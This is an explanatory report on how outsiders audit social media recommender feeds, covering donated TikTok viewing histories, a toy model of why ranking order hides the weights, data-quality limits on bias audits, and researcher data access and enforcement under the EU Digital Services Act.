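These are useful facts about what people watched, but they are weaker evidence about the algorithm. The researchers think TikTok probably limits videos from followed accounts. That may be right, but the viewing history does not record whether someone found a video in the main feed, in the separate feed of followed accounts or through a friend's link. The researchers also give two explanations for the stable 45%, either of which would produce the same files: predicting what people will finish may be very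 hard, or TikTok may keep people scrolling by deliberately mixing in videos they will skip.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same data to estimate how many videos TikTok had chosen because of a user's known interests. They examined the first 1,000 videos shown to each of the 220 donors with at least 1,000 views. The export does not contain this information, so they used a set of rules. A video counted as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50.

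Some videos will match by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users and applied the same rules.

| Feed | Videos that the rules counted as personalised |
|---|---|
| Real users | A little over 50% |
| Five automated accounts that behaved at random | 31% |
| Real users' videos, shuffled between them | 20% |

After allowing for chance matches, they concluded that 30% to 50% of the videos reflected the user's interests. The shuffled feeds are a good check because they use the same donors and videos. The automated accounts are a weaker check because they ran about ten months after the last donated view, so part of the difference could come from changes TikTok made in between.

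The researchers also found that likes and follows had the strongest influence on personalisation. Users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, while those with the least personalised feeds liked 3%. But when someone likes many videos, later videos have more chances to match one of them, so the researchers' rules will tend to count that person's feed as more personalised even if TikTok ignores likes. An earlier experiment by Boeker and Urman, which the study cites, provides better evidence. They controlled what automated accounts did and also found that following had the most influence, ahead of liking.

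Another problem with calling these the users' first 1,000 videos is that donors already followed 40 accounts on average on the first day in the files. This suggests that many histories begin some time after the person joined TikTok.

### Why the order does not reveal the weights

Neither study tried to recover TikTok's ranking formula. The toy platform shows why that would be so difficult. Suppose an auditor knows all nine predictions and the weights on likes and viewing time, but not the weight on shares. If that weight is *w*, the scores are:

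A = 0.50 + 0.02*w*

B = 0.20 + 0.06*w*

C = 0.35 + 0.01*w*

A ranks above B when 0.30 is greater than 0.04*w*, which means that *w* is below 7.5. B ranks above C when 0.05*w* is greater than 0.15, which means that *w* is above 3. A always ranks above C. So the order A, B, C fits every weight between 3 and 7.5:

| Weight on shares | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.39 | A, B, C |
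| 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.42 | A, B, C |

In practice, an export would not include C, so the auditor could not rule out a weight below 3 and would know only that *w* is less than 7.5. Even that limit depends on the predictions, which exports usually omit. If the model had given B a 3% chance of a share instead of 6%, B's score would be 0.20 + 0.03*w*, and A would come first for any weight below 30.

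More donors would help if the predictions were available. Suppose another donor's feed contained two videos that scored 0.40 + 0.02*w* and 0.22 + 0.06*w*, and the second ranked above the first. The weight would have to be above 4.5, and the two feeds together would narrow it to between 4.5 and 7.5.

Without the model's predictions, auditors can't work out the weights even from thousands of feeds. If the company doubled the weight on shares and the model halved every predicted chance of a share, all the scores would stay the same, so an auditor couldn't tell the two systems apart from any list of videos. An auditor could look at how often donors really share videos, but this gives only a rough average. Zannettou and colleagues found about 25,000 shares in 9.2 million views, far too few to estimate the chance that one person will share one video.

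X published the weights in August 2026, but an auditor still needs the predictions to recalculate a ranking.

### Donors, feedback and changes to the model

Missing data on candidates also limits much simpler audits. If donors' histories contain almost no videos from small creators, the platform may have ranked those videos low, never considered them, or had few to choose from. People inside a company can investigate which explanation is right. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) used a news app's logs to compare what readers prefer, what the app shows them and what they read. But outsiders can't check the result, because only authorised staff had access to the data and the company cannot publish raw logs that might identify readers.

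People who donate data may also differ from other users. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their adverts at Americans, but anyone could take part, and 52% of the participants came from Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Only 3%, or about ten people, came from Europe. Even with the 9.2 million views, a comparison between Europeans and Americans would depend on those ten people.

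Payment also attracted some cheating. The researchers caught 31 duplicate or nearly identical donations, which would have cost them $571. The study also included only people who still used TikTok. Leaving out those who had lost interest and quit may exaggerate how much use grows over time. The researchers found the same growth when they analysed only donors who had been active for all 120 days, but that doesn't rule out this bias, because those donors had also stayed on TikTok.

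A feed and its user also influence each other. Suppose a donor's weekly viewing of gardening videos rose from 5 minutes to 30 over two months. The donor may have moved to a house with a garden and started watching every gardening video that appeared. Or the platform may have shown one such video, recorded that the donor left it running, and then shown more. A search for "how to prune roses" just before the increase would support the first explanation. Without a clue like that, the two histories would look the same in the exported data.

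Finally, the platform may change its model during the study. The donated TikTok histories ran from July 2020 to February 2022, and Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores any changes in that time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of earlier audits were hard to reproduce and stayed valid only briefly. Its automated accounts that followed creators received fewer personalised videos than the earlier study suggested, possibly because TikTok had started to explore new users' interests more.

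Experiments on users cause similar confusion. If one donor has the standard share weight of 5 and another is in a test group with a weight of 10, they will see the same three videos in different orders. An auditor who assumed that both had the same weight would conclude from the first donor's data that it was below 7.5 and from the second's that it was above 7.5.

### How poor data misleads an audit

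The error in a real audit is hard to measure because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) avoided this problem by simulating two audits of models they had built themselves. One model used data on 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict whether they would reoffend within three years. The other used data on 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State to predict whether they had public health insurance.

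For each model, the researchers measured whether it treated racial groups differently. They then repeated the audit with worse data, at three levels of access:

| What the auditor receives | What the simulations found |
|---|---|
| Totals of correct and incorrect predictions for each group | Generally reliable, even with random noise added for privacy, unless the sample is small or the noise very strong |
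| Individual records with the model's predictions, or a way to obtain them | Reliable if the sample is large and complete |
| Individual records without predictions, plus the type of model and its settings | Can be reliable, but the auditor has to train a copy of the model and needs more data |

Small samples were a serious problem. In one case, the true difference between the groups was 7 percentage points, but the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500.

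Data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more personal data than necessary, can also undermine an audit. The parole audit became unreliable after the researchers removed the five to seven least important types of information, and the insurance audit after only two or three. The problem arises when the auditor has to run the model on the reduced records. If the records already include the model's predictions, removing other columns does not affect the comparison between groups.

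Missing values distorted the estimates more when they affected one group more than the other. The researchers deleted 1% of the values in the five most important columns, but only for the disadvantaged group. With the model's predictions, 72% of their estimates still fell within the range they had obtained from complete data, compared with only 25% when they had to train a copy of the model.

Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones, performed worst. Companies can offer it to auditors to protect people's privacy. All four methods the researchers tested made existing differences between groups look smaller, and one always hid them completely. An auditor who relied on such data could wrongly clear a biased model.

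These error rates do not transfer directly to feeds. The simulated models produced yes-or-no outputs, and the auditors knew everyone's race and actual outcome. A feed repeatedly ranks many videos, with no correct order to compare against. Zaccour and colleagues expect that auditing systems with more complex outputs would require even more detailed data. They also mention data donation as a setting in which auditors might have to train a copy of the model. Outsiders could hardly do this for TikTok, because they have neither the model's settings nor data similar to its training data.

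Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs at least several hundred records per group, even with good data, which is still a useful warning. In a study that compares people, this means several hundred donors per group, more than most groups in the TikTok study had. The simulated samples were also random, while donors choose to take part, so the results of a real donation study are probably less reliable than its number of records would suggest.

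Donated data is likely to have uneven gaps too. TikTok gives some users a much longer viewing history than others. If the longer files came mostly from one age group, a simple count would make that group look more exposed to dieting videos, so researchers should compare the same number of days for everyone. Deleted videos are harder to deal with. If TikTok removed the most harmful ones, they would be among the 17% of videos for which Zannettou and colleagues could find no details, so an audit of harmful content would miss them.

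### Test accounts and browser extensions

Automated test accounts can fill some of these gaps because they let the auditor decide what the user does. To find out whether watching gardening videos brings more of them, a researcher could open two groups of accounts on the toy platform, have only one group watch such videos to the end, and compare the feeds. Each group needs several accounts because two identical accounts may see different videos by chance. Chen and colleagues made a similar check in their test of adverts and found that invented people who were very alike received similar adverts. This makes it more likely that the differences in the adverts dissimilar people received came from their traits.

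Meßmer and Degeling describe one such experiment, in which Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated YouTube accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The study found that YouTube's recommendations led users, especially those on the right, to increasingly radical content. But automated accounts may not behave like real people. Most platforms also forbid test accounts, and may detect them and treat them differently.

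A browser extension records what a real user sees. It can capture each item's position, the items the user scrolled past, and any explanation the platform displays. None of this depends on what the company puts in an export. But the extension can't recover anything from before the user installed it, and it misses what they watch in a phone app. It may also copy other people's data, and the platform may try to stop it, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory.

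| Method | What it adds to donated exports | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Controlled behaviour, so the auditor can change one thing at a time | Real habits and long histories |
| Browser extension | Positions, items scrolled past and on-screen explanations | Earlier activity and phone apps |
| Collecting public pages | Details of videos, including ones that no donor saw | Personalised feeds |
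| Survey | Age, opinions and how the feed affected someone | Direct evidence of what the algorithm did |

None of these methods reveals the candidate set, the predictions or the weights.

Platforms can run better experiments than any outsider because they can change the feeds of real users. Twitter, for example, kept a control group of users on a timeline without algorithmic ranking. Its researchers compared them with everyone else and found that the ranked timeline amplified posts from the mainstream right more than those from the mainstream left. According to Meßmer and Degeling, even this study could not explain the difference.

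Outside researchers could use part of that design in a donation study. They could ask a random half of the donors to stop liking videos for a month, then compare the two groups' exports. Some donors would forget, but researchers could still measure how the request affected real feeds, which they cannot do with ordinary viewing histories.

### Questions that donated data can answer

Donated exports are best suited to showing what happened to the donors. They are much less useful for explaining why it happened, and they can't show what the platform considered and rejected.

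| Question about the toy platform | Can donated exports answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did this donor watch video B in March? | Yes, if the file goes back far enough |
| Did video B appear in their feed if they scrolled past it? | Only if the export includes such items |
| How much of the donors' viewing comes from accounts they follow? | Yes, for the donors |
| Did donors' viewing change after the platform announced a new ranking system? | Yes, but the new system may not be the only cause |
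| Do young adults watch more dieting videos than older people? | Only with enough donors of each age and equally complete files |
| Does watching gardening videos make more of them appear? | Not without a controlled comparison |
| Why did the platform leave out video C? | No |
| How much does a share count? | No |

Many audits combine several of these questions. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of young adults in a personal crisis whose feeds show them too much material about self-harm. Donated histories could show how many of these videos each donor watched and when the number started to rise, as long as the videos were still online. Test accounts could show whether watching one such video leads the platform to recommend more. An auditor would need the company's internal records to find out whether the platform had other videos to choose from and why it ranked these ones higher. Vetted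 researchers can request some of those records under the Digital Services Act.

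## Researcher access and transparency duties under the Digital Services Act

The GDPR lets a person ask about their own records. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mainly with the risks that large platforms create for society, so it provides access to data about many users at once and lets regulators examine the ranking system itself. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Designated services have four months to comply, so Reddit, which the Commission designated on 31 August 2026, has until the end of December.

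Suppose the toy platform has grown that large and has its European headquarters in Ireland. It now owes something different to each audience:

| Audience | Provision | What the toy platform owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Articles 27 and 38 | The main ranking criteria in plain language, and a feed without profiling |
| Researchers | Article 40(12) | Data that is public on the site, such as posts and like counts |
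| Vetted researchers | Article 40(4) | Non-public data for one approved project |
| Independent auditors | Article 37 | The data, premises and answers they need for a yearly check of compliance |
| National regulator and Commission | Article 40(1) and (3) | Data for monitoring compliance, and an explanation of how its algorithms work and how it tests them |
| Commission | Articles 69 and 72 | Inspections, and access to databases and algorithms |

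The platform must also assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's mental well-being, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Researchers can use Article 40 only to study these risks or, if they are vetted, the measures platforms take against them. Wanting to know why one item ranked above another is not enough, but a study of whether the feed gives young adults too many dieting videos would qualify.

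Article 37 auditors may see more than any other outsider, but the platform selects and pays them, and it can remove confidential details before publishing their report. The latest reports came out at the end of 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built a searchable library to help people use the reports.

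### The notice and the feed without profiling

Article 27 applies to almost all online platforms, with an exception for small companies. Platforms it covers must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. The toy platform could write that it ranks videos by how likely a user is to like or share them and how long the user is likely to watch. It could add that it gives predicted shares more weight than predicted likes because it wants to promote videos people pass on.

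That notice discloses a choice by the company, which the counterfactual about gardening videos omitted. But everyone receives the same notice, and it need not contain any numbers. If the company raised the weight on shares from 5 to 10, B would overtake A and the notice would still be accurate.

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The toy platform could, for example, rank videos by total shares in the user's country. An auditor could ask volunteers to open both feeds on the same evening and compare them. The comparison would show how much the personalised feed differs from that alternative, but not which of a volunteer's records caused the difference.

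The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how it offered this option on Facebook and Instagram. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta gave no technical justification for its design at the first hearing, and on appeal dropped its objections to the order to change the interface. Users in the Netherlands now have a new interface.

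Platforms and data protection regulators disagree about what platforms must do once a user chooses a non-profiling feed. In its final guidelines of September 2026, the EDPB expects platforms to present the feed options equally and to stop collecting and processing data to profile the user while that feed is active. DOT Europe (2025), an association of internet companies, had objected to the draft, arguing that the DSA only requires the option to exist and be easy to reach. In its view, platforms may continue any profiling that is otherwise lawful.

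DOT Europe has the better reading of Article 38, which regulates the feed, not data collection. The EDPB can instead rely on the GDPR, under which a platform would need another good reason to keep profiling someone for a feed they have switched off. DOT Europe also criticised the draft's advice against keeping a history of users' choices between feeds. Auditors need that history to tell which of the two feeds produced a donated viewing record.

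### Applying for non-public data

Researchers ask the platform directly for public data. For non-public data, a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator assesses the researchers and then demands the data on their behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's coordinator, so it handles requests to TikTok, YouTube, X and Meta's platforms.

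*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out most of the procedure. Suppose the university studying dieting videos wants three months of data on a random sample of 100,000 users of the toy platform: their age groups, what they saw, which videos the system considered, its predictions and scores, and any experiments the users were in.

1. The university applies through an online portal, either to the Irish coordinator or to the one in its own country. It must show that its researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and will publish their results free of charge. It also discloses its funding, explains why it needs each type of data and describes how it will protect the data.
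2. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" or tell the university why it will not. It can take longer in justified cases.
3. The reasoned request sets the dates on which access begins and ends, and the security conditions.
4. The platform has 15 days to seek an amendment, and the coordinator has another 15 to decide on it.
5. If the platform disagrees with the decision, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.
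6. The platform provides the data with the documentation needed to understand it, such as codebooks and records of changes.

The mediator must be in place within 20 working days, and mediation can last another 40. If everyone used all the time available, the process would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits.

The resulting data could be far better than donated data, because a random sample would include people who would never volunteer and the platform's records would include videos that users never saw. Researchers also know better than GDPR users what to ask for, because each platform must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it leaves out.

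Personal data is mainly a security issue in this procedure. The platform can't argue that the GDPR forbids sharing users' records, because the delegated act treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation that justifies the sharing. Researchers need their own legal basis, and the coordinator may consult the data protection authority. For sensitive records, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse data without taking it away. The environment's operator has to log who accesses what and provide enough computing power for the study. The platform may run the environment itself, but it can't restrict which analytical software the researchers use unless the reasoned request provides for that.

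### Scores, experiments, weights and code

Article 40(4) refers to "data" without listing what that includes. The preamble of the delegated act gives examples, some of which closely match the toy platform's records.

| Record | Closest wording in the delegated act | Can a vetted researcher request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impression log | "individual-level content exposure and engagement histories" | Yes |
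| Interest labels and embeddings | "data used to personalise recommendations" | Yes |
| Predictions, scores and candidate sets | "data related to content recommendations" | Very probably, if the platform stores them |
| Recommender experiments | "the results of A/B tests" | Yes, at least for features tested before launch |
| Ranking weights | None that names them | Probably, as data related to recommendations |
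| Code and trained model | None that names them | Doubtful |

A/B tests are experiments like the toy platform's trial of a higher weight on shares.

It is doubtful whether Article 40 gives researchers a right to see a platform's code. Paragraph 3 requires platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, but only to the Digital Services Coordinator and the Commission. A platform would argue that legislators deliberately gave researchers access to data but let only regulators examine the algorithm. Researchers could reply that an algorithm's weights are numbers in a settings file and therefore data like any other. That argument is good for weights but weaker for a whole program.

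The requirement that the data be necessary and proportionate may limit researchers more than the definition of data does. A university does not need the ranking algorithm's weights to find out whether young adults see more dieting videos. To find out whether rewarding shares contributes to this, it would learn more from an experiment in which the platform gave shares a weight of 5 for one group of users and 10 for another than from a list of current weights. If the second group saw 12% more dieting videos, for example, the difference would be good evidence of an effect that files donated by users could not isolate.

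Some records may no longer exist. If the toy platform deletes its candidate sets after each visit, the coordinator must consider whether the platform has properly explained its lack of access and whether that lack is permanent or temporary. The university could propose that the platform keep the sets from a small sample of future visits, but the delegated act does not clearly oblige the platform to do so.

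### How Article 40(5) differs from a refusal

Under Article 40(5), a platform that receives a reasoned request can ask for an amendment only if it does not have access to the data, or if handing the data over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would be sufficient for the research.

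The toy platform could object that its predictions and scores, taken together, reveal the weights. Whether the weights pass the three-part trade-secret test would matter less than under the GDPR, because the delegated act treats commercial considerations as "a ground to modify the means of providing access to the data", not as a ground for automatic refusal. The coordinator has to assess how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the security conditions already prevent it. If the university can study the scores only in a secure environment, a competitor has little chance of obtaining them.

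| | Access request under the GDPR | Vetted request under the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the demand | The user | The national coordinator |
| Trade secrets | Can justify withholding part of the answer | Usually justify stricter security |
| Other people's data | Can justify redaction or withholding | The coordinator sets safeguards; not a listed ground for amendment |
| If the platform does nothing | The user has to complain or sue | The platform is defying a regulator and risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover |

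The platform still has ways to weaken a request. As "other data", it might offer totals for each age group, which could be enough to count dieting videos but not to analyse scores. It might also offer synthetic data, which made differences between groups look smaller in simulations by Zaccour and colleagues. The coordinator decides whether the substitute is good enough and may consult an independent expert.

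A platform can also go to court. Matheson advises companies that if they think a researcher is not entitled to any data, they may have to challenge the reasoned request through Irish appeal routes as soon as they receive it, and that the time limits are tight.

Trade secrets can become a problem again when the university publishes. The coordinator may consider proposed non-disclosure agreements when it sets the conditions, but the researchers have promised to make their results public. They could report the 12% difference without disclosing the two weights, but other researchers would then have to make their own vetted request to check it.

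### Requests so far

Before the portal opened on 28 October 2025, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reports that 103 of them planned to apply within the first year and expected to submit 602 requests in total. By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission. Most sought data from social media platforms. The Commission said the applications concerned risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

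The gap between 602 and 49 may partly reflect optimism among survey respondents, since announcing a request is much easier than writing one. The first decisions are also unlikely to have encouraged other applicants. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes an application for TikTok data that a team submitted through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, because it failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not written enough about its independence from commercial interests or proved that it could keep the data secure.

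The application was also rejected because the team had not proved that they were vetted researchers. This is puzzling, because under the delegated act researchers obtain that status through the application itself. The coordinators have since been preparing guidance, so some of these failures may be due to early confusion. But TikTok did not have to raise any objection about trade secrets, because the application never reached it.

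Matheson, writing at what it called a very early stage, expected the Irish coordinator to issue a reasoned request soon. Coordinators must publish a summary of every request they issue, including the data and security conditions, so researchers will be able to see which kinds of ranking data regulators accept requests for.

### Public data and the fine against X

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023 and gives researchers access to data that is "publicly accessible" in a platform's interface, in real time where technically possible. Researchers do not need to belong to a university. With this data, the university could count the dieting videos on the toy platform and see how many views each has, but it could not see the viewers' ages.

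On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, including €40 million for breaching its duties on researchers' access. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made the decision public in January 2026 as evidence of European censorship. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) respond that the dispute concerned posts already visible on the site, and that anyone could have bought similar access for $5,000 a month.

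X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had approved fewer than 5%. Three employees assessed the applications part-time. X sometimes asked for more details on one point and then rejected the application over a different one. Successful applicants could download a million posts a month for six months, which Fabbri describes as a tenth of what Twitter's former academic programme had allowed.

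X defended many of its rejections by interpreting the law narrowly. The Commission rejected its main arguments:

| X's position | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Research must concern EU risks directly and exclusively | It may cover other countries if that helps explain risks in the EU |
| Studying how people misuse X is not studying X's systems | Research on use and content also counts |
| Researchers outside the EU raise data protection problems | They are eligible, and X must make sure that any transfer complies with the GDPR |
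| Its terms can forbid scraping, the automated copying of pages | A contract cannot ban eligible researchers from doing this |

A tool that supplies posts on request does not show which posts the algorithm would have shown someone. The Commission considered scraping necessary for research into how X's recommender systems work. Marsh and Seiling conclude that researchers do not need to ask permission before scraping, although X may block them until they show that they are eligible. It is less certain that a personalised feed counts as publicly accessible data, even if every post in it is public.

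The decision does not set out how researchers can challenge a refusal. They might try suing, as Danny Mekić did over his hidden account, but Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court against the largest platforms.

X had 90 working days to fix its breaches concerning researchers' access (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission required X to give researchers free access without undue delay, let them request larger quotas, and stop banning eligible researchers from scraping. It accepted X's action plan on 15 July 2026. Elon Musk, who controls X, is trying to have the €120 million fine overturned, and the United States says it will join the case (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). If the fine is overturned, researchers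 could lose their best legal authority for scraping without permission.

### Meta, TikTok and the investigations of feeds

In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) summarises the complaint as burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can reply or offer binding commitments before any final decision.

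More than a year later, there was no public sign that either case had ended. The European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November 2026, shows no fine against either company. Meta's binding commitments of 30 November cover reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions, and The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that the Commission closed only those two parts of its case.

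The Commission is also investigating the feeds themselves.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2026 | X | Investigation of its recommender systems and its AI model Grok |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding that design features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings calling for changes to its "For You" feed |

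The headline of Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) states the concern in the TikTok case. A rabbit hole is a feed that fills with more and more of the same material.

The Commission can investigate this far more directly than a researcher can. It can send inspectors to a company's offices, require staff to explain an algorithm, and order access to databases and the algorithm itself. In January 2025, it ordered X to preserve records, demanded information, and asked for access to some of its data interfaces. For the toy platform, the Commission could take the history of a 19-year-old who saw many dieting videos, rerun the model without the first few, and see whether the rest would still have appeared.

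The Commission needed little of its investigative power to fine X. Fabbri observes that it relied on X's answers, independent studies, interviews and tests that outsiders could mostly repeat, and expects that proving a feed addictive may require greater use of its powers. Evidence the Commission gathers with those powers will not automatically reach researchers, because the Commission presumes that the evidence in its investigations is confidential. Fabbri suspects that this secrecy comes more from habits formed in competition law than from a real risk of exposing business secrets.

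### X's published code as a test

X has gone further than the DSA requires in one respect, by publishing ranking code and, since August 2026, working weights. Anyone can access them without applying, proving their independence or waiting 80 working days.

Readers of X's code found things that no sample of user data would have shown, such as a function for labelling posts by political leaning. The function had no apparent effect on the ranking, so logs of what users saw would not have revealed it. Anyone could also use the weights to criticise X's priorities, including its emphasis on copied links.

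But the release lacks what an auditor needs to test the live system, including the full trained model and the predictions for real users. A toy example shows why that matters. Suppose the toy platform publishes its code with the weights 1, 5 and 0.1. Under that formula A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.50, but a user reports that B came first. There are several possible explanations:

- The user was in a test group with a share weight of 10.
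- The company changed the weight for everyone after publishing the code.
- The scores were as published, but a later step moved A down, perhaps because the user had just seen another video by the same person.
- The model made different predictions for this user.

The published code is consistent with all four explanations. An auditor with the stored predictions and scores could narrow them down. If the predictions were the original ones and the log recorded 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, the platform must have used a share weight of 10, and the auditor could check the user's experiment record to see whether that weight applied only to a test group. If the log recorded 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, something changed the order after scoring.

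The same check on 10,000 random visits would show whether X normally uses the published formula. The Commission could order the necessary access, and a vetted researcher could request the logs and compare them with the public code. X would not have to publish its full model or show the researcher the private parts of the program.

Publishing code also doesn't help answer the university's original question of how many young adults saw dieting videos, because the answer depends on what people posted, what they watched and what the model predicted from that. Scraping is one method that could help answer such a question on X, but X's terms prohibited it while its ranking code was public.
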